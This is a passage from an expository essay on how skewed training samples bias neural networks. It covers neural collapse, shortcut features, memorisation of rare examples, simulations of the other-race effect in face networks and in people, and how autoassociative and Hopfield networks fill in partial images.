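Collapse is rarely that complete. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five by giving pairs such as airplanes and dogs the same label. A network trained on the five labels showed neural collapse by the usual measures, but within each of the five tight clusters, the two original classes still formed separate smaller clusters, even after 1,000 passes through the training images. An automatic clustering method could find these smaller clusters, and a simple classifier built on them identified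 the original ten classes in new images with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. A network can therefore represent a group separately even when its training labels don't distinguish that group. The hidden groups in this experiment were equally large, so it doesn't show whether a rare group would remain as visible.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether collapse explains bias against minority groups. They suspected that training examples collapse onto class averages dominated by the majority group, and that this biases the last layer. They measured the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between classes, a ratio that goes to zero if a network collapses. The ratio did not approach zero on any of four standard datasets with spurious features, two of images and two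 of text, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual.

The researchers rejected their hypothesis. Their networks had already been trained on other data and needed only brief further training, which may be why they did not collapse as those of Papyan and colleagues did. The result is evidence against collapse as the cause of the bias. Skewed averages remain a possible cause, because groups can keep different averages in a network that has not collapsed, and the mix of groups then affects the prototype as in the simple account. Hill and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on new data helps minority groups mainly when the new data are better balanced across groups, as that account would suggest.

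### Where new inputs land

Even a fully collapsed network may not place new inputs near the average of their class. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse separately on training and test images. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the spread within classes shrank for the training images but not for the test images, although both came from the same population.

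They also explain why we shouldn't expect new images to collapse onto the right points. Training can collapse a sample of any size, even ten images. If new images also collapsed correctly, ten examples would be enough to produce the best possible classifier. One can even construct a network that maps every training example to its class average but labels all new inputs at random, so collapse on the training sample is compatible with any behaviour elsewhere.

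For a new population, the network still applies the nearest-average rule, but the rule works only if the network places the input nearest the average of its own class. Training corrects that placement only for the examples in the sample. A new European face resembles many of them and tends to land near their average. A Southeast Asian face may differ from all of them in some features, and the loss never penalised the network for letting those differences move the face towards another class. Longer training may make this worse. In some experiments by Hui and colleagues, networks with more collapse had learned features that were less useful for a new task, probably because collapse removes differences between members of a class that the new task may depend on.

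Some researchers doubt that a single point describes a class well. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that measurements of network features and of the part of the brain's visual system that recognises objects do not support collapse to one "prototype" per class. Hui and colleagues also found a few networks whose training examples kept a noticeable spread. When examples stay spread out, the class average is the middle of a cloud, and the cloud's shape matters too.

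### Simple features come first

Where a network maps a minority input depends on the features it has learned to rely on. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a model with two features, a core one, such as the shape of an animal, and a spurious one, such as the background. Both features indicate the right label in the easy group, as for a cow on grass, but the background indicates the wrong label in the hard group, as for a cow on sand. The best classifier for the hard group alone is as accurate as the best one for the easy group alone, but it gives the background the opposite weight.

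A numerical example shows how the training mix affects the model's reliance on shape and background. Suppose cows and camels are equally common. Cows average +1 on the shape feature and camels −1. On the background feature, both animals average +2 on grass and −2 on sand. Values vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. If 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, the average cow has a background value of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 and a shape value of 1. The average camel is at −1.8 and −1. The nearest-average rule then recognises 98.7% of animals on their usual background (the easy group) and 10% of the others (the hard group). With a 50/50 mix, the two backgrounds cancel and only shape separates the averages, so the rule recognises 84% of both groups. Ignoring the background is fairer, but it lowers accuracy on the easy group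 by almost 15 points, so minimising average error on the skewed sample favours using the background.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adds to the problem. It repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. If the weights in this example start at zero and we use the usual loss, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the class averages on that feature. The weight on the background therefore initially grows 1.8 times as fast as the weight on shape. Networks tend to first learn the features that separate most of the examples by a wide margin, which researchers call simplicity bias. Once the network labels the easy examples confidently, they contribute little to further changes, and the hard examples begin to have more influence.

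*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reports this order of learning on coloured handwritten digits, where most images of each digit share a colour. During the first two passes through the training sample, the network's output depended almost entirely on the colour rather than the shape of the digit.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, followed the process for much longer. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which most images of a class have the same kind of corruption, such as blur or noise, and a few exceptions have another. For about 60 passes through the sample, accuracy rose quickly on images with the usual corruption, and the features moved towards collapse. The network then began to fit the exceptions. By the end of 500 passes, its loss on the exceptions in the training sample was zero, but its accuracy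 on new exceptions was still low and their features had not collapsed. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the features of the same kind of network collapsed as expected. Wang and colleagues conclude that a feature space built on a shortcut is hard to rebuild later, particularly when few examples contradict the shortcut.

### Memorising the exceptions

A network can fit rare training examples without learning to recognise others like them, because it can use the incidental details of each example. A photograph of a cow on sand may also contain an oddly shaped cloud and a torn ear. By associating these details with the label "cow", the network can classify that photograph correctly while still relying on the background to classify others.

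When there are many incidental features, a small change to the weights can make such a correction with little effect on other inputs. Suppose each input has 10,000 incidental features, all independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training adds one ten-thousandth of an example's incidental features to the weight vector, the score of that example rises by about 1, while the score of any other input typically changes by only about 0.01. The rare example is now more likely to get the right label, but the scores of other cows on sand barely change. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) analyses a classifier with core, spurious and incidental features of this kind, and finds that the error on new members of the minority group rises with the weight on the spurious feature.

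*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a network memorised examples from Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. For land birds on land, accuracy was 97.3% on the training photographs and 97.0% on new ones. For land birds on water, it was 47.8% on the training photographs and 35.7% on new ones. The researchers then switched off up to three of the internal channels that most affected a group's loss. Training accuracy shifted by as much as 12 percentage points for the rare groups and at most about 2 for the common ones. Accuracy on new photographs of the rare groups stayed relatively stable, which suggests that the channels stored particular training examples.

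Part of the contrast may have a simpler cause: when a network is right on about half of a group, many of the group's members probably lie close to a boundary, so any disturbance changes more labels than it would in a group with 97% accuracy. Memorisation also explains only a small part of this network's failure. Its accuracy on the two groups of land birds differed by almost 50 points on the training photographs and by about 61 points on new ones. Roughly four fifths of the gap was therefore already present on the training photographs, and reliance on the background is the more likely cause of that part. In the experiment with 50 images per small class, by contrast, the network fitted its training images and still failed on nearly all new ones.

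The number of rare examples affects whether it is easier for a network to memorise them or to rely less on the background. A single photograph of a cow on sand gives no way to distinguish the features such cows share from those peculiar to that photograph. If there are many such photographs, the network would have to memorise each one separately, while reducing the weight on the background would help with all of them.

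## Simulations with small face networks, and the human effect they model

Small networks for storing faces also fitted a few rare training examples but did worse on new faces from the same group. O'Toole, Deffenbacher and colleagues (1991), in *Simulating the "other-race effect" as a problem in perceptual learning*, trained a network on 95 faces of one race and five of another. It restored all 100 almost perfectly, but it restored new faces of the rarer race less well than new faces of the common one, and its versions of the rarer-race faces looked more alike. The researchers wanted to explain the other-race effect in people. Their network is simple enough that its errors can be explained with algebra.

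### A network trained on 95 faces and five

The researchers had 319 photographs of young Caucasian and Japanese adults, about half of them men. They lined up the eyes, cropped out the clothing and enhanced the lines. Each photograph was 151 pixels wide and 225 high, and they treated it as a vector f of 33,975 numbers, scaled to length 1.

The network is autoassociative, which means that it learns to reproduce its own input. Such networks can also fill in missing parts of a picture, though here every input was complete. The network consists of one large table of connections, A, with a row and a column for each pixel. It starts as

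A = f_1 f_1ᵀ + f_2 f_2ᵀ + … + f_n f_nᵀ

where each term lists the product of every pair of pixels in one training face. To restore a face f, the network multiplies it by A:

Af = (f_1·f) f_1 + (f_2·f) f_2 + … + (f_n·f) f_n

The number f_1·f measures how similar the input f is to the first training face. The output is therefore a blend of all the training faces, each weighted by its similarity to the input. Since all faces are somewhat alike, 95 majority faces would dominate the blend even when the input is a minority face.

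An error-correction rule, known as the Widrow-Hoff rule, reduces this problem. It picks a training face at random, compares it with the network's output and replaces A with

A + γ (f − Af) fᵀ

This moves the output for that face a fraction γ of the way towards the face itself. The rule repeats this step many times with smaller and smaller values of γ.

O'Toole and colleagues trained the network on 95 Caucasian and five Japanese faces, and then, from scratch, on 95 Japanese and five Caucasian faces. They scored each restoration by the cosine of the angle between the original and restored lists of numbers, which is 1 for a perfect match. Training faces of both races averaged 0.98. New faces of the majority race scored higher than new minority faces in both runs. The minority faces still scored above chance, because all faces have the same basic layout.

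To measure how similarly the network represented the new faces, the researchers restored 50 of each race and averaged the cosines between all same-race pairs. The minority faces were again more similar to one another in both runs. The disadvantage moved to the Caucasian faces when they became the minority, so it cannot simply be that Japanese faces are harder to represent. Networks trained on a 75/25 mix also represented new minority faces less well, but the difference was smaller.

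### Why the minority faces crowd together

The eigenvectors of A explain both results. An eigenvector is a pattern that the network returns unchanged except in scale. Here the eigenvectors look like faces, and any training face can be reproduced as a weighted sum of them. They are equivalent to the patterns found by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for describing a sample with as few features as possible, so O'Toole and colleagues treat them as the network's features. The first eigenvector resembled a typical face of the majority race, much as a skewed class average would.

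Once error correction is complete, the network keeps only the part of a new face that its eigenvectors can reproduce. Suppose each face has three features. The first is 1 in every face, majority faces differ only in the second, and minority faces differ only in the third. A network that has learned only majority faces always sets the third feature to 0. It restores the majority faces (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0) exactly, but it turns both minority faces, (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, −0.5), into (1, 0, 0). Each minority face has a cosine of 0.89 with its restored version. The network raises the cosine between the two minority faces from 0.6 to 1, while the cosine between the two majority faces stays at 0.6.

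The five minority faces in the real training sample help a little. They add at most five eigenvectors to the 95 or fewer that the majority faces supply, so the network can represent only a few of the ways minority faces differ. Many features also vary in both races, so the real network doesn't fail as badly as the one in the example.

In the fully trained network, minority faces are restored poorly more because there are few of them than because they are a small share of the sample. Adding majority faces can only add eigenvectors, so it can't make the restoration of a minority face worse. The share matters when a model keeps only the leading eigenvectors. These are ranked by how much of the whole sample's variation they account for, and a feature that varies in only 5% of the faces usually ranks low. The effects of number and share can't be separated in the 95/5 runs because the total was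 fixed at 100 faces.

### From restoring faces to recognising them

The researchers also simulated a memory test. The network classified a face as seen before if the cosine between the face and its restoration exceeded a threshold. With all the eigenvectors it made almost no mistakes, so the researchers made the task harder by keeping only a few. Even then, it recognised majority faces no better than minority faces. The researchers suggest that race was probably the largest difference between faces in the sample, so the first few eigenvectors represented it.

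In *Classifying Faces by Race and Sex Using an Autoassociative Memory*, O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (1991) found support for this idea in a similar network. They trained it on 40 Caucasian and 40 Japanese faces without race labels. Using the second eigenvector alone, they then classified 167 faces by race with 88.6% accuracy.

The other-race effect did appear when the researchers separated long-term experience from the memory test. They combined the network trained on 95 Caucasian and five Japanese faces with a second network, which had learned 40 faces of each race for the test. The two networks contributed to each restored face with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which the researchers call arbitrary. The combined network was better at telling learned faces from new ones when the faces were Caucasian than when they were Japanese. The researchers didn't have enough Japanese faces to run the reverse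 test, so the result may only mean that the Japanese faces in this collection were harder to remember.

Haque and Cottrell (2005), in *Modeling the Other-race Advantage with PCA*, ran a similar test in both directions. They extracted 20 eigenvectors from 44 Caucasian and four Asian faces and used them as features to describe all other faces. Their model then stored ten new faces of each race and judged 20 of each, the ten stored and ten others. It classed a face as familiar if it was similar enough overall to the stored faces. Because the stored set was balanced, the imbalance in the first 48 faces could affect the result only through the features.

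Over 50 repetitions with randomly chosen faces, the model wrongly accepted 21% of the new Caucasian faces and 42% of the new Asian ones. When Asian faces were the majority in training, it did better on them. With 24 training faces of each race, it wrongly accepted 30% and 32%, and recognition did not differ significantly between the races. These results are better evidence than the 1991 memory test that the training sample causes the effect, although the balanced sample also had six times as many minority faces as the skewed one.

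The model also accounts for a search task in which other-race faces have an advantage. The psychologist Daniel Levin had found that people who show the other-race effect are faster at finding a face of another race among faces of their own than the reverse. Haque and Cottrell calculated how improbable each new face was, given where the training faces lay in feature space. Minority faces were more improbable, which would make them stand out among majority faces. They lie far from the majority's average, but the features separate them poorly from one another, so a system can easily detect that a face is unusual and still confuse it with other unusual faces.

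### When a skewed sample does not produce the effect

Furl, Phillips and O'Toole compared several kinds of face recognition algorithm in 2002. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) summarizes their study as finding that accuracy depended on race only in algorithms that derived their features from training faces, and not in those whose features programmers had fixed in advance.

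Furl and colleagues found that learned features produced the human pattern only when experience also warped the feature space to favour the distinctions that matter among majority faces. Otherwise, the algorithms recognised minority faces better. This may be because minority faces lie far from most others in memory, so an algorithm rarely mistakes them for majority faces. But Haque and Cottrell's model produced the human pattern from PCA alone, without any training to separate individuals, so the outcome probably also depends on details such as how many features a model keeps and how it compares faces.

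The effect also appears in networks that are not autoassociative. Wallis (2013), in *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, used a network in which artificial neurons compete to respond to each input, and trained it on 43 German and seven Japanese women's faces. With ten output neurons, the network gave a distinct pattern of responses to 75% of the German faces but only 28% (two of seven) of the Japanese ones. One neuron covered the region of feature space that held most of the Japanese faces, while the others divided up the German ones.

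Seven faces are too few for a precise estimate, but a simpler simulation gave a clearer comparison. Wallis generated 1,000 artificial faces from one group and 100 from another, and the network was worse at telling apart faces from the smaller group. When both groups had 1,000 faces, its neurons represented them equally well. *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* also reports that its model was better at identifying faces of whichever race it learned from. Researchers have since run similar tests on deep networks.

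Wallis also blanked out the lower half of each face or replaced it with someone else's. This changed the network's responses to German faces more than its responses to Japanese ones. For the Japanese faces, the network seems to have relied on a few coarse features that the change left intact.

Tasks that don't involve individual identity can give different results. *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults* tested several models on classifying faces as male or female. Only one showed an other-race effect, which was not statistically significant, and two did better on Chinese faces than on Caucasian ones. The models therefore failed to reproduce the effect that people in the same study showed on this task.

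### Equal accuracy with different similarities

Two networks can be equally accurate and still represent the same faces differently. Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman, in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism*, trained two networks to classify faces as male or female, one on 44 photographs and the other on 45 different ones. Each network classified about 89% of the other's training faces correctly. The researchers then charted which faces each network placed close together, and the charts differed in important ways.

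The different training samples may not be why the networks' charts differ. Guarini and colleagues trained two more networks on all 89 faces, starting from different random weights. Both classified every face correctly, but their charts could still differ.

Guarini and colleagues were arguing with the philosopher Paul Churchland about the theory of knowledge. Churchland had proposed that a network is reliable because distances in its feature space match real similarities between things. They replied that people can judge a network's reliability from its answers without knowing anything about those distances. That is true for faces like the ones in the test, but the 89% accuracy on held-out faces may not carry over to another population, and Guarini and colleagues did not test one.

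### Experience and the other-race effect in people

The idea that people learn to recognise faces from a skewed sample is much older than the networks. In 1914, Feingold proposed that people can tell members of a race apart in proportion to their contact with that race.

Many experiments have confirmed the effect, and a meta-analysis of 159 articles published between 1969 and 2021 found it to be moderate. People correctly recognised more of the faces they had studied, and wrongly recognised fewer new ones, when the faces were of their own race. *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect* adds that the results vary with the race of both the participants and the faces. Physical differences don't seem to explain the effect. According to *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, neither measurements of faces nor behavioural experiments suggest that the faces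 of any race are more alike than those of another.

In *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave 20 East Asian and 20 white people in Toronto a standard memory test with Chinese faces and another with white faces. The average own-race advantage was 1.29 times the standard deviation of the individual differences for the East Asian participants and 0.57 times for the white ones. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 90% of East Asian people and 72% of white people like those tested do better with faces of their own race. The white participants did about as well as the East Asian ones on the Chinese faces, perhaps because they lived in a diverse city.

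A meta-analysis of 54 studies with 8,418 participants found only small relationships between people's contact with another race and how well they recognise its faces. One reason may be that most studies don't account for when the contact took place. *A critical period for faces* reports that enough contact in childhood eliminated the difficulty in recognising other-race faces, while contact in adulthood did not help. Other-race faces became much harder to learn after about age 12.

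This pattern fits the simulations if people, like the networks, form most of their features early and then use them for every face. But the participants weren't randomly assigned to their childhood surroundings, and people who grow up among several races may differ in other ways. Studies of children adopted from other countries also support this explanation, although adoption isn't random either.

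Adults can still improve with training. O'Toole and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which practice improved recognition of other-race faces but not of own-race faces. McGugin and colleagues (2011), in *Race Specific Perceptual Identification and Individual Training with Faces*, compared practice at telling individuals apart with equal exposure that did not require it. They concluded that practice at telling individuals apart is one source of the own-race advantage. The number of faces of each race that a person has seen is therefore an incomplete measure of their training sample, since someone might see hundreds of faces on a train and never need to tell them apart.

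Experimenters can control someone's whole history with a group only if the group is new to everyone. In *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect*, Sanchez, Martin and Soto (2026) invented races for this purpose and used training to produce an effect similar to the other-race effect. This is some of the most direct evidence that learning can cause the other-race effect. In *Learning History Modulates Recognition but Produces Limited Changes in Feature Use*, a related experiment with alien faces, McCarthy, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that training affected recognition but only slightly changed which features people relied on. This result is hard to reconcile with the simulations, which explain the effect almost entirely in terms of features.

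### Do other-race faces look more alike?

The networks place minority faces too close together. Shoura and colleagues looked for the same crowding in people by recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). Their 40 participants viewed 30 East Asian and 30 white male faces many times. For each pair of faces, a program used the recordings to predict which one a participant was viewing. It was more accurate when the faces were of the participant's own race.

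The researchers used these results to place the faces in a feature space for each group of participants. Own-race faces were farther apart than other-race faces, as expected from the simulations, but only by 2.78% for the East Asian participants and 1.44% for the white ones. People with a larger own-race advantage in the memory tests also tended to have a larger one in the recordings, with a correlation of 0.41 after the researchers allowed for the participants' race. When they analysed the two recording sessions separately, the own-race advantage was significant only in the first, possibly because the participants had learned the faces by the second.

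Shoura and colleagues then used the distances to construct a picture of how each group perceived each face. Another 46 people compared the two versions of every face without being told which group each version came from. They tended to judge the version from participants of the other race as more typical of the face's race, younger and more expressive. This resembles the autoassociative network, where a face loses some of its individual features and moves towards an average.

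The method may account for part of this result. It builds each picture from features detectable in the brain signals, and less distinct signals provide less information about how a face differs from the average. The more average pictures may therefore partly reflect the same lack of distinctness already found in the signals. The researchers did check that the pictures weren't simply blurrier.

Direct judgments of similarity don't show the same crowding. In *Differences between the perception and the recognition of cross-race faces*, Chinese participants judged African faces to be the most distinct from one another, African participants chose white faces, and white participants chose Chinese faces. Differences in contact did not explain the results. In a follow-up experiment, white participants remembered white faces better even though they did not judge them to be more distinct. Crowding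 in perception therefore can't fully explain poor recognition.

*Independent Control of Race and Identity Information Reveals the Hidden Structure* matched identity across versions of a face that differed in race, to test whether racial appearance alone causes the effect. The other-race effect disappeared, although participants still showed the usual advantage in categorising other-race faces by race. The eigenvector account can explain this if the same features distinguish individuals in both races, because features learned from one race would then also distinguish individuals of the other. In the three-feature example, the minority faces became identical only because they differed from each other in a feature that was constant among the majority.

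Exposure can also change what people consider normal. Webster and colleagues found in 2004 that the boundary between two categories of face moves after people look at faces from one of them. In *Race-contingent aftereffects suggest distinct perceptual norms for different race faces*, Jaquet, Rhodes and Hayward had Chinese and Caucasian participants look at distorted faces and measured how this changed which faces looked normal to them. The changes depended partly on the race of the faces, which suggests that people have a separate average for each race rather than one for all faces. Separate averages would prevent the majority race from dominating a shared one, but they would not help people tell two members of a less familiar race apart if the features for doing so were missing.

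### The social explanation

Many psychologists think that motivation matters as well as experience. *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) eliminates the other-race effect (ORE)* describes the view that people look for distinguishing features in members of their own group, but in members of another group mostly notice the features that mark the group, which don't help tell its members apart. Some experimenters have reported that the effect disappears when they motivate participants to pay attention to individuals. The meta-analysis of 54 studies also found that more prejudiced people did worse at identifying members of other groups.

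Other findings count against a purely social explanation. The effect also occurs in places where the races do not differ in social standing in a way that would reduce motivation. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, reasoned that if people process own-race and other-race faces differently, skill with one should not predict skill with the other. They found that it was a good predictor in both a matching task and a sorting task. However, people who concentrate harder would do better with both kinds of face, so the correlation does not rule out a difference in processing.

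The two explanations may also be compatible. *A critical period for faces* describes two proposals that combine them. In one, motivation helps only people who already have a minimum of experience. In the other, motivation adds to the effect of experience only where the groups differ in socioeconomic status. Yaros, Salama and colleagues (2019), in *A Memory Computational Basis for the Other-Race Effect*, found evidence that part of the effect arises after perception, when people have to keep memories of similar faces separate.

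The simulations are not enough to decide between these explanations. A network has no attitudes towards the faces it learns, so its errors show that a skewed sample can produce something like the other-race effect without prejudice, but not that it does so in people. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the common practice of drawing conclusions about the brain from a network that behaves like a person. The face networks show why this inference is difficult, because O'Toole's error-correcting table and Wallis's competing neurons both produce the effect but work in different ways. O'Toole and colleagues described their network as an exploratory tool rather than a model of how people recognise faces.

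The networks also receive a fixed set of photographs, whereas people partly choose whose faces they study. Someone who has little interest in members of another race gets less practice at telling them apart. A social motive could therefore create the skewed sample that the simulations start with.

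## Experiments on filling in partial images

The autoassociative networks in the face simulations received complete faces. Other researchers covered part of the input and studied how a network filled in the missing part. The result depends more on the training sample when the visible part provides less information.

### Compressing a face

The computer scientist Garrison Cottrell built some of the earliest networks of this kind. *EMPATH* (Cottrell and Metcalfe, 1990) describes one that compresses photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. The 4,096 pixel values feed a middle layer of 40 units, which feed 4,096 output units. Training adjusts the connections until the output resembles the input. Forty numbers can't record every pixel separately, so the network has to use regularities in its training photographs. These photographs showed 20 psychology students feigning up to eight emotions each.

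The middle units capture roughly the same patterns as principal component analysis, and each pattern covers the whole face rather than just a nose or a mouth. The output is therefore close to a weighted sum of facelike patterns extracted from those 20 students' faces. If someone covers the mouth in an image, the visible pixels still activate the middle units, whose patterns include a mouth. Cottrell and Metcalfe note that an earlier version of the network could complete noisy or partial faces in this way.

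For that earlier version, described in *Categorization of faces using unsupervised feature extraction*, Fleming and Cottrell (1990) trained a compression network on 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures of other things. They then fed the values of its middle units to a second network, which learned to determine whether a picture showed a face and, if so, the person's identity and sex. The second network stayed accurate over a considerable range of partial or shifted pictures.

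Paul Churchland, whose theory Guarini and colleagues criticised, made this work widely known in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995), where his examples include a familiar face with the eyes covered. Patricia Churchland, in *Brain Wise* (2002), gives more of the results. The network identified familiar people behind a bar unless the bar hid the forehead, probably because the hair across the forehead differed from person to person. It was 98% accurate on new photographs of the people it knew. With strangers, it always recognised that it was looking at a face but got the sex right only 81% of the time. (She puts the training set at 11 images, but 11 was the number of people.)

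Naming a partly covered face was easier than it may sound, because the network only had to tell each person from ten others, all of whom it had seen uncovered about six times. The visible part of a face can be enough to identify someone even if the network fills in the covered part incorrectly. The result for the forehead also depends on who was in the sample. If everyone wore a headscarf, the hairline would not help tell people apart, and a network would have to learn to rely on other features.

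Paul Churchland, in *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?* (2007), argues that trained networks cope with hidden input because they have prior knowledge of the world's structure. He adds that perception is only as good as this background knowledge, and that faulty knowledge produces chronic errors. Knowledge that is accurate for the population a network was trained on can be faulty for another.

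### How the covered part gets its values

In a simplified network with one learned feature, the feature is a pattern u of differences from the average training face, scaled to length 1, and every training face is the average plus some multiple a of u. Suppose part of a face is replaced with the same part of the average face. If the remaining pixels account for a share s of the squared length of u, the network measures only s × a of the pattern. It therefore moves the replaced part a share s of the way from the average to its true value.

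When s is 0.8, one pass restores 80% of the difference. If we put the original visible pixels back and run the network again, the total rises to 96%, and a third pass done the same way raises it to 99%. After k passes, the restored fraction is 1 − (1 − s)^k. If the visible pixels contain none of the pattern, s is zero and the covered part stays at the training average however many passes we run.

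Filling in works only for faces that fit the patterns in the training sample. If eye spacing and jaw width are strongly correlated in the sample, the network will fill in the jaw based on the eyes. It will do the same for a face from a population without that correlation, and more passes will bring the jaw closer to the wrong value. The restored part therefore depends on both the sample's average and the correlations between its features.

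In *Face Recognition across Large Viewpoint Changes*, O'Toole, Bülthoff and colleagues (1994) used this kind of completion to recognise heads from new angles. They laser-scanned 68 volunteers from in and around a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. A front view doesn't show the sides of the head, so they filled in the unseen surface with the average of all 68 heads. They trained an autoassociative network on one view each of 51 heads, then tested it on all three views (front, three-quarter and profile) of every head.

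The network classed a head as familiar if its output was similar enough to the input. It made no mistakes when tested on the view it had learned. After learning the shape of heads from the front, it recognised 97% of them in three-quarter view and wrongly accepted 8% of the unlearned heads. In profile, it recognised 79% and wrongly accepted 36%. The smaller the area common to both views, the worse the network did. Tests with skin colouring instead of shape gave a similar pattern.

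These figures don't measure how accurately the network restored the unseen side. O'Toole and colleagues compared each output with an input whose unseen side was still the average head, rather than with the complete scan. All the heads also came from one local sample, so the unseen side of a head from another population would have been filled in with the average Tübingen cheek and ear before the network processed it.

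### Recall in a Hopfield network

The networks above blend what they have learned. A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, instead settles on a single pattern. Each of its units has the value +1 or −1, like a dark or light pixel. To store a set of patterns, the network gives each pair of units i and j the connection

w_ij = the sum, over all stored patterns, of x_i × x_j

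The connection is positive if the two pixels usually match and negative if they usually differ. Recall then goes as follows:

1. Set the units to the damaged picture.
2. Pick a unit, multiply the value of every other unit by its connection to this one, and add up the products.
3. Set the unit to +1 if the total is positive and to −1 if it is negative.
4. Repeat with other units until none of them changes.

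For example, suppose a network stores the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1) and starts at the same pattern with the last pixel wrong. Each of the four correct pixels contributes +1 to the total for the last pixel. The total is 4, so the last pixel changes to +1, which restores the stored pattern. The process always stops because no step can raise the energy, −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j, where s_i is the current value of unit i. The patterns where it stops are called attractors, and an attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it.

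When the stored patterns resemble one another, the attractor can be a prototype that was never stored. Suppose the patterns are copies of one prototype in which each pixel has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the network starts at one of these copies. At a pixel that is wrong in this copy, the copy itself contributes 1 towards keeping the wrong value. Every other copy is weighted by its overlap with the starting copy, which is the share of pixels that match minus the share that differ, or 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Each of these copies has an 80% chance of being right at that pixel and a 20% chance of being wrong, so on average it contributes 0.36 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.22, towards correcting it. Five other copies contribute 1.08 on average, which is just enough to correct the pixel.

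The network tends to keep the quirks of two or three copies, but with many copies it replaces the quirks with the prototype, as in Knapp and Anderson's model of dot patterns. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) derived a fuller condition for when a prototype is stable in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*. Their simulations confirmed that a prototype's attraction grows with the number of examples and how well they agree.

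By the same arithmetic, the network can fail to preserve a rare pattern. For example, it might store 95 copies of a majority pattern and five of a minority pattern that differs from it in a quarter of the pixels, giving an overlap of 0.5. If the network starts at the complete minority pattern, then at each pixel where the two differ, the minority copies contribute 5 towards the minority value and the majority copies contribute 95 × 0.5 = 47.5 towards the majority value. The network therefore turns the minority pattern into the majority pattern.

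In a large network, the minority pattern is stable only if its overlap with the majority pattern is below 5/95, or about 0.05. The two would have to differ in more than 47% of their pixels, and faces are far more alike than that. With 50 copies of each, the totals are 50 against 25, so the minority pattern is stable. The storage rule also matters, since the error-correcting rule in O'Toole's 1991 network preserved even the five rare training faces.

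*Learning Viewpoint Invariant Face Representations from Visual Experience* used a generalised Hopfield network that links pictures seen close together in time, so timing as well as resemblance can put pictures in the same basin.

After training on sequences of turning faces, this 1998 network placed several views of the same face in one basin of attraction. It did so even though a front view of one person can share more pixels with a front view of someone else than with a profile of the first person.

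### When the unusual face wins

A minority pattern can have the larger basin. In *Mapping attractor fields in face space*, Tanaka, Giles and colleagues (1998) proposed that a face with few close neighbours in feature space should attract inputs from farther away, because fewer other faces also attract them. They had 40 people rate how distinctive faces from college yearbooks looked, then blended distinctive faces with typical ones in equal parts. Students chose which of the two original faces each blend resembled more.

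Participants chose the distinctive original on 60% of trials, rather than the 50% expected if only distance mattered. The figure was 62% when all three faces stayed on the screen, so the result doesn't depend on distinctive faces being easier to remember. It fell to 55% when the faces were upside down. By varying the blend, Tanaka and colleagues estimated that a face seems equally similar to both originals when 37% of it comes from the distinctive one.

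They found the same bias in a small network that learned three typical faces and one atypical face, each as a list of ten numbers. Given an equal blend of the first typical face and the atypical one, the network gave 30% of its output activation to that typical face, 40% to the atypical face, and the remaining 30% to the other two typical faces. A rule that picks the most active face would select the atypical one, but a rule that adds up the activation for each group would select "typical", because the three typical faces together had 60%.

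This complicates the idea that completion always moves a face towards the average, but minority faces may still be pulled that way. The network was shown each of its four faces equally often, whereas the Hopfield example had 19 copies of the majority pattern for every copy of the minority pattern. A distinctive individual also differs from a member of a rare group, because a distinctive face has few neighbours, while minority faces can cluster together, as they did in the simulations, and so compete with one another.

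### Three ways to guess

Any method that fills in the missing part of an image needs a rule for choosing among possible values. Suppose a covered feature has a value close to 0 for the majority, who make up 95% of the training sample, and close to 2 for the other 5%. If the visible part of the face gives no information about which group the person belongs to, the average of the possible values is about 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and the most likely value is about 0.

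Networks that minimise squared error learn to output the average of the possible values. Here the average is 0.1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.20 for always answering 0, but almost no real face has that value. In a photograph, averaging over many possible mouths produces a blur. Methods that search for a single likely face produce sharper pictures, but in this example they never restore a minority value.

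Visible evidence helps less than one might expect. Suppose the visible part is four times as likely in a minority face as in a majority face. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the face belongs to the minority is

(0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.17

The average guess rises to 0.35, but the most likely value is still 0. To change that value, the evidence would have to be more than 19 times as likely in a minority face as in a majority face.

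A third rule is to pick a value at random according to these probabilities, which statisticians call sampling from the posterior. It would restore the minority value 17% of the time and the majority value 83%, so over many such faces the restored values would have the same mix as the true ones. But its mean squared error is twice that of guessing the average.

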